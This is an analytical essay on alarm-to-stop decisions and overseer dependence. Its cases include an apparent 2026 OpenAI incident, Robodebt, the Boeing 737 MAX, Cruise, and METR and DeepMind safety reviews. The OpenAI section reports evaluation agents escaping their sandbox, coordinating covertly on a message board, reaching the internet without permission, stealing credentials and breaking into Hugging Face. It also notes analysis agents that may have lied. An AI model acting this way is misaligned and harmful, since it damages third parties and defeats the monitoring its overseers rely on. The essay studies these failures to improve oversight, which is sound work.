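The manager can easily see the problems a stop would cause, such as a backlog of claims or an awkward call to the minister's office. The benefit is much harder to see, because a stop that prevents a disaster looks the same afterwards as an unnecessary one. Most warnings are false alarms, so a manager who ignores them will usually turn out to be right. If nobody has defined in advance what requires a stop, the manager also has to choose a threshold under pressure, and will be tempted to set it just high enough to avoid stopping.

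Even a firm decision to stop an agent can fail if staff don't know where every copy is running or who controls the account it runs on.

Toyota's car factories have a well-known solution to several of these problems. As Jeffrey Liker describes in *The Toyota Way* (2004), a worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to call a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work area, and then stops unless the leader has cleared the problem. The worker doesn't need permission or proof, and the leader has a short, fixed time to judge the problem. This is easier in a car factory than in an AI laboratory because factory faults are common and a stop usually lasts minutes, so everyone gets a lot of practice.

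### The OpenAI and Hugging Face timeline

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing several models that it did not intend to release. Some tests measured how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses on its public products. Agents left their isolated test environment and broke into other systems, including those of Hugging Face.

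Most of the dates and times come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier warnings therefore depends on OpenAI.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for one another. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

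On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation and recognised that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and the activity continued.

Late on 4 July, the agents used an internal software service so heavily that it crashed. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' passwords and access keys, and fixed the weaknesses they had identified. On 6 July, OpenAI told the software's supplier about a vulnerability, and on 7 July it resumed cyber evaluations. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

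Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded private code. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

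At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to a timeline by Willison, based on OpenAI's talk at a security conference, OpenAI realized it was responsible for the attack when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials in response to it. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

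| From | To | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Team sees the message board, about 26 May | Break-in begins, 11 July | About 46 days |
| On-call staff advise against a stop, 27 June | Break-in begins, 11 July | 14 days |
| Responders find the serious compromise, 5 July | Break-in begins, 11 July | 6 days |
| OpenAI resumes testing, 7 July | Break-in begins, 11 July | 4 days |
| Break-in begins, 11 July | OpenAI receives an alert, 19 July | 8 days |
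| OpenAI receives the alert, 12:03 on 19 July | Responders begin stopping the runs, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack, 16 July | OpenAI makes the connection, 20 July | 4 days |
| OpenAI makes the connection, 20 July | OpenAI discloses its role, 21 July | 1 day |

The delay on 19 July lasted five and a half hours, which was short compared with the others, but in that time agents read 956 secrets, such as stored credentials, and gained administrator access to a research cluster. They also solved the test problem they had been set, three minutes before responders began to stop them.

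The stop then took days to carry out. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

### Why the tests kept running

The responders on 27 June noticed the activity and correctly identified its source. Knowing the source probably made the activity seem less alarming, because hostile behaviour is routine in a cyber evaluation, as it was in Irregular's tests. The investigation on 5 July found a much more serious problem, but OpenAI treated it mainly as a fault in a software service, so staff repaired the service and let the agents return to it. If they had also treated it as a problem with the models' behaviour, they would have had to ask why the agents tried to get out and whether they would try again.

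The people making decisions on 5 July also lacked important information. OpenAI's public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), acknowledges that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response. Another team had seen the board 40 days earlier, and responders had recognised it again eight days earlier. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board, removing a visible sign of the problem, but the agents soon made a new board.

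Hindsight can make the staff's decisions look worse than they were. OpenAI trains some models to communicate with each other when they share a task, so a message board was not obviously dangerous. Judging the advice of 27 June fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had come to nothing. This defence is weaker for the restart on 7 July, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of part of its infrastructure.

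OpenAI published two accounts on the same day and conceded more in one than in the other. In the technical report, it writes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in the public summary it writes "should have". "Should" is the better word for OpenAI as an organisation, but it is less clearly fair to the on-call staff, because the company only began afterwards to set out which kinds of model behaviour require escalation and what response each needs.

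Stopping on 27 June would have interrupted one evaluation run. After the break-in, OpenAI paused an important stage of training for its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August. The company describes the cost and delay as significant. The on-call staff could not have known in June that the alternative to stopping the evaluation was a pause in training.

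### OpenAI's remedies and the one-day claim

OpenAI has promised severity triggers, a list of behaviours that staff must escalate and the response each level of severity requires. The list is to include unauthorised coordination between agents, which would cover the message board. If staff had followed such a list in May, they would not have needed to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to report what they saw.

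The company also plans to name who can make decisions such as pausing a run, isolating a system, notifying the organisations affected and approving a restart. On 7 July, the authority to restart a system mattered as much as the authority to stop it.

OpenAI has since introduced a rule that on-call staff must pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is a false positive. On 19 July, staff would have had to pause the activity by 12:33 if they had been paged immediately, or by 13:03 if the page had taken another half hour, both before the agents read the secrets at 14:43. However, the July alert came from a general security tool, and OpenAI describes the rule as part of its system for monitoring models' written reasoning, so it would have helped only if staff had also applied it to the security tool's alerts.

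OpenAI says that this monitoring system, which was not running on these evaluations, would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because agents had been reaching the internet for about three days before the break-in. But OpenAI had used its knowledge of what the agents did to improve the monitors it used in its investigation, so success on the same incident is weak evidence of how well monitoring would catch a new kind of misbehaviour. The claim is also hard to assess without knowing how many false alarms the system would have raised during the same weeks.

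A bigger difficulty is that an alert does not guarantee a stop. OpenAI had already received an alert on 27 June, 14 days before the break-in. Staff investigated it, identified the evaluation responsible and advised against stopping. An alert one day before the break-in would have given them less time than the first one did, so the claim matters only if they would have responded to it differently.

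The 30-minute rule might have made that difference, depending on what "false positive" means. The alert on 27 June was accurate, because the suspicious activity was happening. If "false positive" means only that the activity did not happen, staff would have had to pause the run. If it can also mean that the activity happened but was probably harmless, staff could have reached the same conclusion in under 30 minutes and recorded that they had followed the rule.

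OpenAI could give on-call staff a disguised version of the June alert and count how many pause the run. It is developing ways to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to an alert, but someone could still respond and decide to let the evaluation continue.

The rule covers when to pause, but the events of 5 to 7 July also show the danger of restarting too soon. Before approving a restart, the person in charge should be able to explain what the agents did and why they would not do it again, and should ask other teams whether they have seen anything similar. In July, asking other teams might have brought the observation from late May to the leaders who needed it.

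### Robodebt

Published accounts suggest that people at OpenAI failed to understand or share the warnings. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, some officials understood the warnings and hid them.

Robodebt was an automated system for recovering welfare overpayments that used simple arithmetic rather than modern AI. The Department of Human Services took a person's pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the period the employer reported, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. For example, a student might earn A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, while the employer reports A$13,000 for the whole year. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden income in the fortnights without work. If a person could not explain the difference to the department's satisfaction, the department demanded repayment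 and added a 10 per cent fee (Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*).

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, investigated how the scheme began and why it lasted so long. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* traces the warnings from 2014, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, there is no evidence that the advice reached Human Services at the time. Human Services' own analysis found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from debts calculated by hand.

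Social Services raised its objections with Human Services in January 2015. In response, Human Services removed references to averaging from its proposal but still intended to use the method. The version that went to a Cabinet committee in March stated that the way the government assessed income would not change.

By early 2017 the scheme drew heavy public criticism, and the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The commission found that the department's permanent head stopped that work out of concern that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, might learn that the scheme was unlawful. Social Services at first withheld its 2014 advice from the Ombudsman. It later supplied the advice with a new, incorrect legal opinion and falsely claimed that Human Services had dealt with the earlier concerns.

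The Ombudsman's investigation might have ended the scheme, but the Ombudsman relied on an assurance that the scheme was lawful. Both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme, which made it easier to continue. Human Services also paid consultants to review the scheme but never took delivery of their critical report. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading Social Services in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four others of corrupt conduct.

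The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual debts, gave even clearer warnings. On 8 March 2017, one of its members ruled that averaging was an unlawful basis for a debt. In a speech he gave as the tribunal's president, the judge Kyrou said that 431 of its decisions between 2016 and 2022 questioned the legal basis for averaging, while about 114 accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. Roughly four in five of these decisions questioned the department's method.

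Each ruling affected only one person's debt, however, and the tribunal had no authority to stop the system that produced the debts. It also did not publish decisions at this level. The department could accept a loss, cancel that debt and continue to pursue everyone else. An appeal would have led to a public hearing and usually a published decision. In May 2018 a recommendation against one appeal included a warning that the appeal could undermine the whole scheme.

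The two departments also kept later warnings from each other. Lawyers Weekly reports that Social Services did not urgently pass on advice it received from an outside law firm in August 2018. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that debts that relied solely on averaging had no proper legal basis. Human Services did not tell Social Services for six weeks.

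The government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising such debts, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. This was five years after the first legal advice and about 32 months after the tribunal's ruling of March 2017. The commission knew of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. Those deaths may have prompted reviews of individual cases, but neither department substantively reviewed the scheme in response.

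Severity triggers would have helped little here because the officials applying them wanted the scheme to continue. When those in charge may hide a warning, someone else needs to be able to see and act on it. The commission recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not, and that the tribunal publish important welfare decisions. That tribunal's 2024 replacement must publish such decisions, and its president must inform ministers of systemic problems.

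Kyrou thinks these changes would have led the tribunal to address a scheme like Robodebt by March 2017, though he concedes that the department could have avoided a ruling from the tribunal's senior panel by settling the case. The changes make it much harder to hide a warning, but ending a scheme would still usually require action by the government or a court.

### Pausing when in doubt

A company that paused at every alert would miss no real danger, but it would get very little work done. Suppose a laboratory receives 200 severe alerts a year, of which four are real. Within 30 minutes, staff can identify 150 of the false alarms and one of the real alerts. That leaves 49 alerts in doubt, three of them real. Each missed event causes £2 million of harm that a pause would have prevented.

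| What staff do when in doubt | Unnecessary pauses | Real events missed | Total cost if a pause costs £20,000 | Total cost if a pause costs £200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 3 | £6.02 million | £6.2 million |
| Pause | 46 | 0 | £1 million | £10 million |

With the cheaper pauses, stopping when in doubt saves about £5 million a year, even though 46 of the 50 pauses turn out to be unnecessary. With the more expensive pauses, it costs more than it saves. A pause is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds the cost of pausing divided by the harm the pause would prevent. This threshold is 1 per cent for the cheaper pause (£20,000 ÷ £2 million) and 10 per cent for the more expensive one. About 6 per cent of the doubtful alerts are real, which is above the first threshold but below the second.

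The choice of default matters because people can rarely prove much in half an hour. Pausing work when in doubt, instead of continuing it, shifts the burden of proof from the person who is worried that the system is dangerous to the person who wants to continue. On the evening before the shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching in cold weather. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that managers had put the engineers in the position of having to prove that the launch was unsafe. Their data was worrying but too incomplete to prove this, though it should have been enough to delay the launch if the managers had needed to prove that it was safe.

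Pausing by default can lead staff to dismiss real alerts. After 46 unnecessary pauses, they may start clearing alerts too quickly, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did when they dismissed correct warnings about its training environments. If staff wrongly clear all three of the doubtful real alerts, the unnecessary pauses will have delayed work without preventing the harm. Managers should therefore check a sample of cleared alerts and avoid treating every unnecessary pause as a mistake.

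The calculation also assumes that the laboratory bears the whole cost of a missed event, but in July much of the harm fell on Hugging Face. If the laboratory bears only a tenth of the £2 million, continuing costs it £620,000 a year and pausing costs £1 million, so it saves money by continuing even though society as a whole loses.

Making companies pay for the harm they cause would correct this. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an inquiry into the incident in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declined to attend, Hawley argued that AI developers should pay for the damage their systems cause (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

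Liu also reports that a legal advocacy group had sued OpenAI the day before. The group is seeking a court order rather than damages. The order would forbid the company and its agents from entering other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI accepts that the incident was serious but says the lawsuit has no merit. The order would give OpenAI a stronger reason to act on warnings, but the company would still decide which warnings require a pause.

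Laboratories can also make pauses cheaper by letting engineers save an evaluation's progress and resume it the next morning. A pause might then cost £2,000 instead of £20,000. At that price, staff should pause even when the alert has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real, and an on-call engineer who pauses an evaluation at three in the morning has much less to justify.

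## Overseers who depend on those they oversee

Regulators and outside evaluators may never hear about a warning raised inside a company, because they mostly learn what the company shows them. Even an honest and skilled overseer can end up repeating the company's conclusions. Aviation and robotaxi regulators had this problem years before anyone asked to inspect an AI laboratory.

### Four kinds of dependence

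Suppose a government inspector has to check the company that supplies a benefits agency's AI agent. The inspector asks for the agent's logs, and the supplier's engineers send the ones they consider relevant. They leave out logs from an older version that they believe nobody uses any more, but two regional offices still use it, and it contains the fault. Because the inspector depends on the supplier for information, the inspection can miss the fault even though nobody has lied.

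The inspector may also depend on the supplier for expertise. If the logs contain thousands of entries with the same error code, and one of the supplier's engineers says the code is harmless, an inspector who cannot test that claim will probably accept it. The inspector then reports the engineer's assumption as a finding.

An inspector depends on the supplier for access when the supplier can refuse the next visit. The inspector may put off asking about a second product until next year, for fear that a difficult visit will be the last. Each compromise can be sensible, since some access is better than none, but the supplier ends up influencing what the inspector asks without saying anything.

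The most familiar kind of dependence is financial. An evaluator who needs the supplier's next contract has a reason to be lenient, but payment can weaken oversight even if every evaluator resists that pressure. For example, five evaluation firms might honestly differ in strictness, so that they would report a certain borderline fault 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 per cent of the time. A firm picked at random would report it 70 per cent of the time on average. If suppliers keep rehiring the most lenient firm, the figure falls to 50 per cent, even though no firm has lowered its standards.

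### Dependence, capture and concealment

Dependence is easy to confuse with regulatory capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture as regulation that repeatedly serves the industry instead of the public because the industry works to make it do so. In the same book, the law professor James Kwak describes a milder form, cultural capture, in which regulators come to share the outlook of the people they regulate because they move in the same circles. An inspector who relies on a supplier's engineers for years may well come to share their outlook too.

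Capture and dependence call for different remedies. Replacing a captured inspector could help, but the new inspector would still need the same logs from the same engineers. In a third problem, deliberate concealment, someone knows that the overseer needs a fact and withholds it, as Australian officials did when the Ombudsman investigated Robodebt. Penalties can deter concealment, but they do little about omissions that nobody noticed. An outsider who finds a document missing may not be able to tell which of the three problems explains it.

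### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered an automatic function called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. In the original design, MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It needed two kinds of sensor reading to activate and could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It could now move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air could activate it.

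The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify Boeing's 737 MAX, but it delegated much of the work to Boeing. Under a programme that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and paid employees who checked designs against the regulations on the FAA's behalf. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX by November 2016. An FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw about 1,500 of these Boeing employees.

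The inspector general's 2020 timeline of the certification shows how some FAA staff missed the change to MCAS. Boeing had presented the function early on as a modification of an existing system that would rarely activate. FAA flight-test staff knew about the later increase in its power, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots would need told the inspector general that they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 panel with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded that the FAA's limited awareness and involvement had left it unable to assess Boeing's proposals for MCAS independently. The inspector general reported in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the function until after the first crash.

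The FAA's oversight of MCAS failed in large part because the agency depended on Boeing. It had the legal right to ask about the system, but its engineers relied on Boeing to tell them which parts of the aircraft were new enough to examine.

The Boeing employees who represented the FAA on the programme also had divided loyalties. The House transportation committee's 2020 report describes a simulator session in 2012 in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the FAA's representatives knew about the session, and none told the agency. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting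 it.

In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training group about MCAS. The company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines and $243.6 million as a criminal penalty. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022, and in November 2025 a judge dismissed the charge against the company at the government's request. The deception worked because the training group had no other source of information on how MCAS behaved, even though colleagues elsewhere in the FAA knew.

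### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met regulators the next day. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise planned to play the full video without explaining what it showed. In several meetings a poor internet connection froze or blurred the picture, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. A written report to the federal car safety regulator also left it out.

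California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned about the dragging from another agency and then had to ask Cruise for the footage. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly on the ground that the company had misrepresented safety information.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise was paying for the investigation, so the finding on intent deserves some caution, although the rest of the report was critical of the company. Federal prosecutors went further, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

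| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000, under a deferred prosecution agreement |

The three fines total about $2.1 million, less than half a day's losses for Cruise, which was losing more than $2 billion a year at the time. The suspension mattered far more. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country within days, its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. California could respond this forcefully because Cruise needed its permission to operate. The state also had a second source of information. Otherwise, it might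 have kept relying on a video call with a bad connection.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

Nobody had comparable power over OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. As Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out, the company did not have to publish the details it did, and it let outside researchers in voluntarily.

The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the data came from the final week. The three researchers saw about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They worked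 through seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations the day before the agreement, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

The Redwood researcher's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), lists other questions that were off limits: the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The team also could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how it had arisen in training. They could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use that model either.

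METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. In August, METR's *Updates* reported roughly $71 million in funding commitments, so METR could have paid for the computing itself, but only OpenAI could supply the transcripts.

For METR's first two visits, OpenAI provided only about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. To test whether the larger collection was complete, the researchers drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. They estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Because OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, the test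 could not rule out a gap common to both, but it would have exposed a careless or one-sided selection of transcripts.

Each of the three team members would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day to finish in six days, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The team therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. METR found that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out that the agents doing the analysis had lied. This is an unusually direct form of dependence for expertise, since the team relied on one of the systems it was investigating.

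OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The noted redactions include some quantities and some context on how the main model had been trained and used. OpenAI also limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and the team paraphrased some of the others.

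Some critics argued that this investigation should not be called independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions, could remove text, and could decline to invite anyone next time, while getting credit for inviting outsiders. The critics wanted something closer to a crash investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate without being invited.

The investigators' own statement supports part of this criticism. In a footnote, METR writes that it depends on good working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. METR still stands by its substantive claims and praises OpenAI for being forthcoming.

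Both positions can be right, because investigators can reach their own conclusions without being free to choose what they investigate. The report is hardly a whitewash, since it corrected the public understanding of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face and showed that far more of them had taken part. But the three researchers could not ask why OpenAI had resumed testing on 7 July, which a regulator would probably have asked first.

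### METR's assessments of Anthropic

METR had much longer at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR again took no payment but accepted free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave more access than METR had expected.

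METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the evaluation team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can do little to narrow that range themselves. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

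That is a respectable reason, since helping competitors speed up could be dangerous, but it also suits a company that wants to protect its trade secrets. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It had weaker terms when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. METR noted at the time that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text.

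METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and judged that the public one understated how much AI was accelerating research. The public version stated that research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

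Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate. However, the uncertainty was so large that the difference between 1.97 and 2 was meaningless, and a reader would naturally take "not yet" to mean that the company was confident the true figure was below 2. Only someone who had read both versions could have objected, and METR had read both because Anthropic allowed it to.

In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It objected, among other things, to the small sample and the framing of a staff survey about AI use. The report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic had been right to leave that evidence out. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR far more access. One case proves little about how companies treat their critics, but this one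 is some evidence against the assumption that evaluators must avoid criticising a company to be invited back.

### What outsiders found in Google DeepMind's safety case

Reviewers can avoid depending on a company's goodwill by working only from what it has already published. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) describes a review that mostly took this approach. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on a published safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind clarified the safety case's main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers had little other contact with the company.

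The safety case covered the risk of Gemini 2.5 Pro "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it understood its own circumstances (situational awareness) and could act unnoticed as well as the best humans can. Its tests indicated that the model lacked at least one of these abilities.

The reviewers challenged the first step, which Google DeepMind had supported partly by claiming that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. They looked for people who had. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in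 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases someone with the right permissions made one change, which passed the normal checks without any need for stealth.

Knight Capital is the weaker example because it falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both examples were also accidents, and a model with a plan that took several steps might still need to hide the early ones. But CrowdStrike shows that ordinary oversight can miss a single change with enormous consequences, which undermines Google DeepMind's reason for requiring exceptional stealth.

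The reviewers found other weaknesses just by reading closely. The safety case did not define "severe harm" or state what would make the case expire, even though the company was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the case relied on. It covered "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant use by a research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

The reviewers could not find out whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release Gemini, or whether it was only a research exercise. They also had no description of the tools and safeguards around the model, and no hazard analysis, if one existed. A document can therefore be enough to show that an argument fails, but it is rarely enough to show whether a system is safe. The reviewers also needed a clear argument to criticise, and they praised Google DeepMind for publishing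 one. A company that published a vaguer argument would have been harder to criticise.

### Access, appointment and pay

An investigator with a legal power of access wouldn't need an invitation, and could have chosen the dates at OpenAI and asked about the restart. In the Boeing case, the FAA already had this power but didn't know what to ask for, so a duty on Boeing to report specific changes would have helped more. Congress added such a duty in 2020, requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. It also limited the FAA's freedom to delegate work on novel designs.

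The best evidence on who should choose and pay evaluators comes from an experiment with 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes the experiment. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements.

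Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants responded by polluting less.

The experiment changed appointment, payment and checking together, so it does not show which mattered most. It also dealt with something a second inspector could measure again with the same instrument. Two competent evaluators can disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous without either having made a measurement error, so a biased evaluator is harder to catch. Random assignment doesn't depend on catching biased evaluators, which strengthens the case for using it.

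METR limits its financial dependence on developers by refusing payment, but donors may not fund evaluators for every developer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a more durable arrangement. Power companies pay fees that cover nearly all its costs, but Congress sets its budget, so a plant operator cannot punish a strict inspector by paying less.

None of this helps with facts that an overseer does not know to look for, but employees often know them. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the securities regulator. In healthcare, where whistleblowers could often claim a share of the money the government recovered, employees exposed 41 per cent.

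Since January 2026, California has protected whistleblowers at frontier AI developers, but only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who found a worrying log might not be covered. Whistleblower protection also does little about problems that nobody inside has recognised, such as the outdated judgement about internet access at the UK AI Security Institute.

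### What only insiders know

The strongest objection to all these remedies is that the people who understand a complex system best are usually the ones who built it, so an outsider who refuses their help will understand less. After the second MAX crash, the FAA's acting head told the Senate that ending delegation would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The gap in understanding between insiders and outsiders may be wider at an AI laboratory, because the system changes every few months and much of what staff know about it is not written down. METR's team needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled its data, and the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case never learned what "internal deployment" meant.

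This objection is a convincing reason to rely on insiders' knowledge, but a less convincing reason to give them control of the oversight. Insiders can explain a system without choosing the evaluator, setting the questions or deciding what the public may read. Boeing employees could have run the MCAS tests while the FAA decided which results it had to see, including the ten-second response in the simulator. Much of the cost the FAA quoted comes from redoing the work from scratch, which isn't necessary for every part of an aircraft or a model. Overseers could repeat a small sample of the company's tests without notice and reserve their full attention for functions whose power has grown since the last approval.

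Overseers also need enough expertise of their own to notice when an explanation is wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts at least two resident inspectors at each operating power plant. They walk the site daily and can get to know it almost as well as the staff do, but they work for the commission, which normally moves them after seven years at most to keep them from becoming loyal to the plant. Similar inspectors at an AI laboratory could read the evidence that Anthropic kept from METR's readers and check whether it supported the published conclusion, without revealing it to competitors. A government would have to pay well enough to recruit them, since the laboratories want to hire the same people.

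## Incidents that fall outside every authority's remit

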